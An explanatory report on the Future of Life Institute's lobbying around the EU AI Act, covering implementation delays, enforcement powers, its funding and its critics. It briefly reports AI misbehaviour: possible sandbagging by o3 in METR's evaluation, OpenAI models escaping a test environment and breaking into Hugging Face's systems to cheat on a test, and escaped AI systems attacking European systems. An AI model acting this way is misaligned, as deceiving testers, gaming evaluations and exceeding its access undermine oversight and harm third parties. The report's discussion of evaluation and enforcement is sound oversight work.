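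This is a reasonable defence of the rules for general-purpose AI, which burden a few very rich companies most. It doesn't answer the complaint about missing standards, which came from firms that sell high-risk systems and are often small. To some extent, the two sides were talking about different parts of the law. The SME Alliance, which the institute had counted as an ally in 2023, now wanted a delay. But it also wrote that large foundation model providers could absorb the costs and small firms could not, which Uuk and Tamkivi would agree with.

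Gabriele Mazzini, who led the drafting of the Commission's original proposal and has since left the Commission, did criticise the general-purpose rules themselves and favoured halting implementation altogether, according to the think tank ECIPE. Bologa, at the Center for European Policy Analysis, thought a delay could give the AI Office time to hire inspectors, but would be credible only if it came with visible progress on hiring and standards.

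On 4 July 2025, a Commission spokesperson ruled out both a pause and a grace period, according to IAPP, a professional body for privacy specialists. The Commission kept to that position on general-purpose AI, and the duties for those models began to apply on 2 August. It changed its position on high-risk systems, and on 19 November it proposed the digital omnibus, which would tie the deadline for those systems to the availability of standards and other support, according to the law firm Slaughter and May.

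In May 2026, Parliament and Council agreed on a version with fixed dates. The deadline for high-risk systems moved back 16 months to 2 December 2027, and the deadline for AI built into products such as lifts and toys moved back 12 months to August 2028. The new law also bans AI-generated child sexual abuse material, as Lewis Silkin noted. It did not change the timetable for general-purpose models.

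The part of the Act that the institute cares about most took effect on schedule, but the part that covers the hiring tool was delayed. For some products the delay may be permanent, because the Act does not apply to high-risk systems already on the market before the deadline unless somebody modifies them significantly. Laura Caroli, who helped negotiate the Act as an adviser to Benifei, said that a hiring system sold before December 2027 "may remain outside the AI Act indefinitely", according to Shadow AI Watch. The MEP Sergey Lagodinsky warned in Tech Policy Press that this rewards companies for selling their riskier systems early.

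### Preparing the regulator

The institute began working on enforcement of the Act well before enforcement started. The Act provides for a scientific panel of independent experts who can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" when they think a model poses a systemic risk. In October 2024 the Commission asked for comments on its draft rules for the panel, and in mid-November the Future of Life Institute's *EU Scientific Panel Feedback* (2024) commented on them article by article.

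The institute's most important request was to let a simple majority of the panel issue an alert, instead of the qualified majority the draft required. It argued that an alert does not bind the Commission and that a stricter requirement would mostly cause delay. It also wanted the AI Office to publish a summary of its decision after each alert, and the experts to publish their declarations of interest within two weeks. For the panel itself, it asked for enough people who can evaluate advanced models, and for room to appoint some from outside Europe, since such expertise is scarce everywhere.

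The panel now has 60 members, and the Commission bars them from having ties to AI providers. Its chair is Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, the founding director of CSER, the Cambridge centre that, like the institute, spotted the gap in the 2021 draft. The vice-chair, Nicolas Moës, has led The Future Society, which signed the institute's 2022 letter.

The institute's most detailed work on enforcement came in spring 2026, in response to the Commission's draft rules for evaluating general-purpose models and conducting proceedings against their providers. The Commission took comments from 12 March to 9 April, according to the law firm CMS's *European Commission Proposes Implementing Regulation for AI Act Enforcement Proceedings* (2026). In *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings*, Uuk (2026) supported much of the draft. The draft would let the Commission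 examine a model's weights (the numbers, set during training, that determine how the model behaves), the infrastructure it runs on, and anything else the provider's own employees can access. The Commission could also make a provider switch off logging, so that the company cannot watch the tests and adjust the model to pass them.

Uuk cited an evaluation of OpenAI's o3 by METR, a group that tests AI models, to show why outside testers need more than ordinary access. METR had said that its set-up could not rule out sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs below its ability. Uuk says METR would have needed to see the model's internal reasoning. The example is a good argument for giving testers that access, but less clearly one for letting them see the weights.

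He then asked for seven changes:

- Evaluators should have no current ties to any provider, should declare their interests publicly and should not work for a provider for 12 months afterwards.
- The Commission should be able to order emergency measures against models already on the market, and at any stage of a case.
- The identity of a company that complains about its model supplier should be confidential by default, because the supplier could raise prices or cut off access in revenge.
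- The rules should set out when the Commission can impose periodic penalties, which grow until a company complies.
- The Commission should publish summaries of its evaluations and let civil society groups and researchers submit evidence.
- Evaluations should last longer for more complex and riskier models.
- Evaluators should be able to test a model both with its safeguards and without them, since safeguards can hide what it is able to do.

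The proposal on past employment is surprisingly lenient. Until August 2028, people could move straight from an AI company into the evaluator role with no restriction based on their former job. After that, a conflict of interest with any provider in the previous 12 months would exclude them. Uuk's reason is that most people who know how to test these models work for the companies that make them. But the Commission's first evaluations, which will set the pattern for later ones, would then have the weakest protection against bias. The European Medicines Agency, which Uuk cites as a model, applies a three-year rule to jobs in the pharmaceutical industry.

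If the Commission uses these powers, it could provide something close to the outside check that the institute failed to get into the Act. Under these powers, though, the Commission chooses which models to examine, and a provider doesn't have to wait for the result before selling a model.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission's powers over general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2026. It can now demand information, evaluate models, order a provider to reduce a risk or withdraw a model, and impose fines. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

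The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). In July, Uuk put the whole AI Office at more than 125 people, on its way to the 140 or more that the Commission planned in 2024, and presented this as progress. The unit's size is probably the better guide to how many models the office can test.

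In July, before the powers took effect, two OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to cheat on the test they were taking. OpenAI later reported that a research model it used only internally had played the broadest confirmed role.

This raised the question of whether the Act covers a model that nobody outside the company can use. In September, Eliška Andrš, the institute's lawyer on enforcement, argued in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (2026) that such models may well fall under the Act and that companies cannot assume otherwise. She thinks this is especially important because companies increasingly use internal models to build the next ones.

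The Act's text is unclear on whether its duties cover internal models. The duties apply to providers who place a model on the EU market, and an internal research model is never placed on the market in the ordinary sense. But the recital on this point exempts a company's own model only if the company uses it for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others, and only if people's rights are not affected. A model that writes much of the code for a commercial product might fail that test. Recitals guide how courts read a law but are not binding, so the Commission or a court will have to settle the question.

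The Commission's first formal step was to send out questions. *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026) reported that more than 30 companies received requests about safety, security and copyright on 1 September. Uuk, citing the news service MLex, told Jahangir in October that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta were among them. In November the Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic again, about their recent safety incidents. According to Uuk's newsletter, it asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed in response. It also asked about reports that new models are getting harder to monitor.

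Some politicians consider this too slow. Axel Voss, who had proposed an early version of the general-purpose rules, complained that companies were not doing enough to avoid losing control of their models and that enforcement fell short of what he wanted. Henna Virkkunen, the Commissioner in charge, has maintained that the Act is already equipped for such incidents. In the interview with Jahangir, Uuk mostly reported what others had said, but he agreed that there was a gap in liability. He said that neither the public nor European businesses are fully protected when a large company's experiment harms them. Voss, Benifei and the Dutch MEP Kim van Sparrentak have raised the same problem since the Commission withdrew the AI Liability Directive.

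Meanwhile the Commission was writing procedures for supervising AI systems whose provider also built the underlying model, such as a chatbot that runs on its maker's own model. The omnibus proposal put the AI Office in charge of these systems, as the law firm Taylor Wessing explained. *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026) describes draft rules that would give the office five years to impose a fine. Any of six investigative steps would restart that period, up to a limit of ten years. Companies under investigation would be able to see the case file only through outside advisers.

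The Future of Life Institute's *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on AI Office Enforcement Proceedings* (Uuk and Andrš, 19 November 2026) broadly supports the safeguards on file access and the limitation periods. It asks for equal treatment on procedural time limits and better protection for third parties who give the Commission information. The request for third-party protection extends the institute's April argument about companies that depend on the supplier they are complaining about.

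## Who pays for the work, who are its allies, and what do critics say?

The institute funds its Brussels work almost entirely from a 2021 cryptocurrency donation. Its lobbying budget there is tiny compared with the technology industry's, but it also gives grants, and at least one of its closest allies in Brussels has taken its money. Critics have objected to the donors, the grants and the focus on extreme risks. Several of these objections are about a wider movement and apply only partly to the Brussels team.

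### Lobbying budgets and meetings

The institute's May 2025 entry in the EU Transparency Register lists six lobbyists, equivalent to 3.25 full-time posts, and seven high-level meetings at the Commission. The institute reported spending €446,619 on EU advocacy in 2024. This covers staff salaries and the fees of Dentons Global Advisors, a public affairs consultancy, according to Longterm Wiki's *Future of Life Institute — Lobbying Spend* (2026), which quotes the entry.

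Non-commercial organisations have not had to declare a lobbying budget since September 2021, so the institute disclosed this figure voluntarily. It is about 3% of the institute's total spending in 2024 and a little under a tenth of the $5.3 million it spent on policy work worldwide, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Annual Report 2024* (2026).

The technology sector's EU lobbying budgets came to €113 million, up 16% in two years, according to *Byte by byte*, a 2023 investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying. That is about 250 times the institute's figure, although it covers lobbying on all subjects, not only AI.

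The group's counts of meetings are a fairer comparison because they cover only AI. Senior Commission officials held 97 meetings on AI in 2023, 84 with industry and 12 with civil society. Google had ten, while the institute's entry lists seven in total. Members of the European Parliament registered 277 meetings on AI between January and mid-October, two-thirds of them with industry and about a tenth with civil society. The busiest month was March, when the two lead MEPs proposed duties for general-purpose AI. These counts leave out meetings with lower-level officials, who do much of the detailed work. The imbalance extends beyond AI. Transparency International EU's *New data, more corporate access?* puts civil society's share of the new Commission's meetings on all subjects at 16%.

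Google, by contrast, complained to the Commission in January 2025, while experts were drafting the Code of Practice, that other stakeholders heavily outweighed the model developers. They did outnumber the developers, since the AI Office had approved nearly 400 organisations to take part. But the developers had their own workshops with the chairs, according to Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*. The other participants had to send in questions beforehand and could respond during meetings only with emojis. Civil society got one workshop of its own, after the third draft, when the organisers said only minor changes were still possible.

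The institute's German disclosures are harder to interpret. In Lobbyregister's *Detailansicht des Registereintrags* (30 June 2026), it declares zero euros and zero staff time for lobbying in 2025, but names three people who lobby for it: Brakel, Tegmark and Anna Hehir. The only project still listed is a treaty on autonomous weapons, although in June 2025 the institute declared in the same register that it wanted changes to the Code of Practice. Perhaps it spent so few hours on lobbying that the figure rounded down to zero.

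### The donors

Elon Musk paid for the institute's first programme of research grants, shortly after its founding, and journalists have mentioned him ever since. His contribution was small compared with the institute's later funding. All donors together gave about $13.5 million from 2014 to 2020, according to the tax data in ProPublica's *Future Of Life Institute*. The institute spent $469,000 in 2020, when it paid no salaries, and slightly more than that on EU advocacy alone in 2024.

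In 2021, the year the Brussels office opened, Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin gave the institute a large amount of Shiba Inu, a cryptocurrency that began as a joke. He expected the institute to get $10 million to $25 million for the tokens because there were so few buyers, but it got roughly $500 million, according to TodayOnChain's *Vitalik Buterin questions political pivot by AI safety group*, a summary of a report by The Block. The institute's 2021 tax return shows $670.5 million in contributions. Its 2021 and 2022 returns also show losses of about $214 million on the sale of assets, presumably because the token's price fell before the institute could sell.

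The German register lists a different benefactor, the Lightcone Foundation, as the only large donor for 2025. The foundation gave about €38.5 million with no restrictions on its use. The Future of Life Institute's *Financial Statements* for the year describe this as several grants totalling $45.2 million and state that one donor supplied 99% of revenue. Other donors gave about $37,000 in total.

Lightcone, however, is a sister organisation of the institute. Its first tax return, for 2022, available on the data site Siviq, lists four board members, Max Tegmark, his wife Meia Chita-Tegmark, Anthony Aguirre and Jaan Tallinn, who all also sit on the institute's five-member board. Lightcone received $162,587,667 from related organisations that year, and Kindora's *Future of Life Institute* lists a grant of exactly this amount from the institute to establish Lightcone. Kindora dates the grant to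 2025, which must be a mistake. The institute therefore moved part of its fortune to Lightcone in 2022, and Lightcone has since been sending money back. Lightcone may have raised other money since then, but it held $148 million at the end of 2022, more than enough to cover the grants of 2025.

The institute partly acknowledges this arrangement. The current version of the Future of Life Institute's *Finances* explains that "funds functioning as an endowment" covered the gap between the institute's income and its spending in 2025. But the German register makes it look as if a big independent foundation supports the institute, and the annual report as if the institute had almost no income. The report gives total income for 2024 as about $85,000, while the tax return shows $21.1 million in contributions. Most of the difference is probably Lightcone money.

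The institute accepts nothing from governments or AI companies, and names Anthropic and Musk's SpaceXAI among the companies it would refuse. Tallinn complicates this, because he has donated to the institute, has been on its board since the beginning, and led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021. An earlier version of the Future of Life Institute's *Finances* made him the one exception to its statement that donors do not influence the institute's positions. The current version is softer, saying that he decides as one of five directors, under the same conflict-of-interest policy as the others. The Brussels papers show no sign that the institute has treated Anthropic leniently. In 2023, Brakel and Uuk used its model Claude as their example of a system that might escape Parliament's rules.

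### The allies

The ten organisations behind the October 2022 letter on general-purpose AI wanted the same rule for different reasons. Digital rights groups such as European Digital Rights and Access Now wanted developers to be held responsible for discrimination that begins in a model's training. These groups also campaign on surveillance, policing and migration, where the institute does little.

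A few groups that focus on the most capable models are much closer to the institute. The Future Society, on the EU register since 2018, is the oldest of them in Brussels. Pour Demain is a think tank whose policy staff followed the drafting of the Code, and CeSIA is a French centre for AI safety. In November 2026 these three published an open letter to the European Council, where the EU's heads of government meet. Two MEPs, Reinier van Lanschot and Lukas Sieper, and researchers including Stuart Russell joined them. They argued that systemic risk had changed sharply during the year, because the latest models, led by Anthropic's Mythos, could carry out dangerous cyberattacks, and AI systems that had escaped control had attacked European computer systems.

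The letter contains three requests, according to Uuk's newsletter:

- The Commission should follow up its questions to AI companies with every power it has, from evaluating models to fining companies and taking models off the market.
- The EU should build the capacity to check what providers declare, for instance about computing power and test results, because the most demanding duties now rest on the companies' own word.
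- EU leaders should support an international Technology Stability Board for AI, which Canada has proposed.

The request for checks is close to what the institute has wanted since 2022, except that the EU would do the checking instead of a certified auditor. Uuk does not name the institute as an author of the letter or mention that it has funded one of the authors.

The Future Society declared €365,000 from the institute for 2023, or 18% of its budget of about €2 million, according to LobbyFacts' *The Future Society* (2024). Two other donors gave more, including the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, which gave €377,000. The foundation manages money for many donors, including Lightcone, so the entry does not show whose money it was.

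This raises a reasonable worry about independence, because an official who hears the same argument from the institute and The Future Society may treat them as two separate voices even though they share some funding. In late November 2023, when France, Germany and Italy were resisting rules for foundation models, The Future Society had two meetings on the AI Act with commissioners' advisers while the institute campaigned publicly for the same rules. Nicolas Moës, the vice-chair of the scientific panel, used to lead The Future Society, and the panel's ban on ties to AI providers does not cover ties to a campaign group's funder.

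The institute's grant to The Future Society is poor evidence that it bought the group's opinion, because funders usually choose groups that already agree with them. The Future Society also disclosed the grant itself, had been working in Brussels for three years before the institute had an office there, and got more than four-fifths of its money from other sources. The harder problem is that outsiders can't see how widely the institute funds allied groups. Its highlighted grants for 2024 include no Brussels group, but they add up to only about half of the $8.4 million it spent on grantmaking that year. In 2025 it gave away $26.7 million, and the audited accounts do not name the recipients.

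### Extinction and present harms

AlgorithmWatch, a European non-profit that investigates automated decision-making, has given the fullest account of the complaint that talk of extinction draws attention from harm AI already does. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Müller and Spielkamp first object to the calculation that an action with even a 1% chance of affecting an almost infinite number of future people has a higher expected value than anything that helps only people alive today. The 1% is the opinion of experts about something that has never happened, not a measured frequency as it would be for coin flips.

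Müller and Spielkamp also suspect that this kind of reasoning favours dangers that are easy to model. Human rights violations can erode democracy, and an eroded democracy may be unable to cooperate against a serious threat. They think this route to collapse is about as plausible as an AI that escapes control, but it has more steps and gets far less attention.

These critics object to effective altruism and to longtermism, the view that effects on the far future should dominate our decisions. They take long-term risks seriously themselves, and they mention the institute only once, as an influential organisation. Their criticism applies more to the Brussels team's motives than to its papers. Brakel and Uuk told effective altruists that they wanted to reduce existential risk, but their arguments to lawmakers were about biased teaching software and recommendations that lead people to extremist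 groups, and those arguments don't depend on how much weight future generations should get.

Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy*, goes further and treats talk of existential risk as a business tactic. He writes that tobacco companies defended themselves by asking for more research, while AI executives warn of future catastrophe to make current harms look small. He cites the March 2023 call for a moratorium, which Musk signed and no company followed, and suggests that its real purpose may have been something else. He never names the institute, which organised the letter. His theory doesn't fit the institute well, because the institute is a non-profit and the biggest AI companies spent the rest of 2023 lobbying against the duties it wanted in the AI Act.

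Kayser-Bril has better evidence about politicians. In September 2023 Ursula von der Leyen repeated the wording of a statement on extinction risk that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had signed. Moments later she praised the voluntary rules that American companies had accepted.

The strongest support for the distraction argument comes from the Code of Practice. Its third draft moved large-scale illegal discrimination from the list of risks that providers must assess to a list they need only consider, while providers still had to assess loss of control. Dinah van der Geest of the free-expression group Article 19 complained that companies would now decide for themselves which harms were foreseeable. Concern about discrimination had brought digital rights groups and the institute together in 2022, so the rights groups had good reason to feel let down.

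But the pressure for this change came from industry. According to Corporate Europe Observatory, Google and Microsoft had both asked for it in identical wording. The institute had kept discrimination as a topic in its own research on systemic risk. But when it stated its aim for the Code in June 2025, it asked for independent assessment of models and did not mention discrimination.

### Billionaires and effective altruism

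In November 2022, a Politico article described the Brussels team as lobbyists backed by Musk. That description was already out of date, because Buterin's gift was far larger than everything the institute had received before. The institute also has links to effective altruism, but the financial link is small. According to the EA Forum, the institute has received $1.9 million from Open Philanthropy, a foundation with roots in the movement. The personal links are stronger. For example, Brakel and Uuk recruited on the movement's forum.

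Müller and Spielkamp worry about funders placing people with politicians, as well as about money. Their main example is from the US, where Open Philanthropy's fellowship programme placed an adviser with Senator Martin Heinrich, who later helped lead the Senate's work on AI. They compare this to a foundation placing an adviser with an MEP who then takes charge of the AI law. The nearest case in the institute's own history is much more ordinary. Annemieke Brouwer took a job at the AI Office, a public body, after her fellowship with the institute's EU team had ended.

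Buterin, the largest donor, is also a critic. He has objected that the institute turned from the technical work he had expected to cultural and political action, and he is uneasy about political campaigns backed by so much money. His complaint is about the institute as a whole, and Brussels is a small part of its political work. The institute kept campaigning despite his objections and maintains that he has no formal or informal role in its decisions, which weakens the claim that he sets its agenda.

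Another difficulty is that, unlike most campaign groups, the institute doesn't have to persuade members or funders every year that it is worth supporting, as long as Lightcone's money lasts. The same few people have also sat on both its board and Lightcone's. On its 2022 tax return, Lightcone counted only one of its four directors as independent.

### Large firms and European ones

Another criticism is that strict rules help the companies they are meant to restrain, because tech giants can afford lawyers and testers that start-ups can't. InfluenceWatch's *Future of Life Institute* reports that critics of the institute's proposals on open-source AI think the proposals would lock in the giants' advantage. InfluenceWatch belongs to the Capital Research Center, a conservative American group that tracks non-profit funding. The institute writes on its own AI Act website that it "works closely with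 leading AI developers to prepare its policy positions", which gives the suspicion some support.

In 2023, 150 European companies made a related complaint in an open letter, warning that the Act's rules for foundation models would bring disproportionate costs and legal risks and open a productivity gap with the United States. Cédric O, a former French minister and co-founding adviser of Mistral, helped organise the letter. He wrote that the rules would in practice prevent European language models from emerging.

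The largest companies lobbied against the rules, which weakens the criticism that the rules benefit them. Corporate Europe Observatory's *The lobbying ghost in the machine* describes a fierce campaign by Big Tech once lawmakers considered covering general-purpose AI. During the trilogue, Microsoft wanted to remove references to independent experts and to exempt models that are not on the market, and Meta sent governments a 134-page document with its own wording for dozens of articles. This opposition does not fully answer the critics, since a company can dislike a rule that hurts its smaller rivals even more.

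The objection was a fair criticism of the institute's July 2023 proposal, which would have required outside audits and customer checks even from small and open-source developers. It is much weaker against the final Act, which reserves its heaviest duties for models with systemic risk. A European company that wants to build one of the most capable models still faces the full costs.

The November 2026 letter argues the opposite, that enforcement would benefit European companies. Firms that build on someone else's model might well gain from better information about its faults. The benefit is less obvious for a developer like Mistral, unless its American competitors face enforcement from the Commission that is at least as firm.
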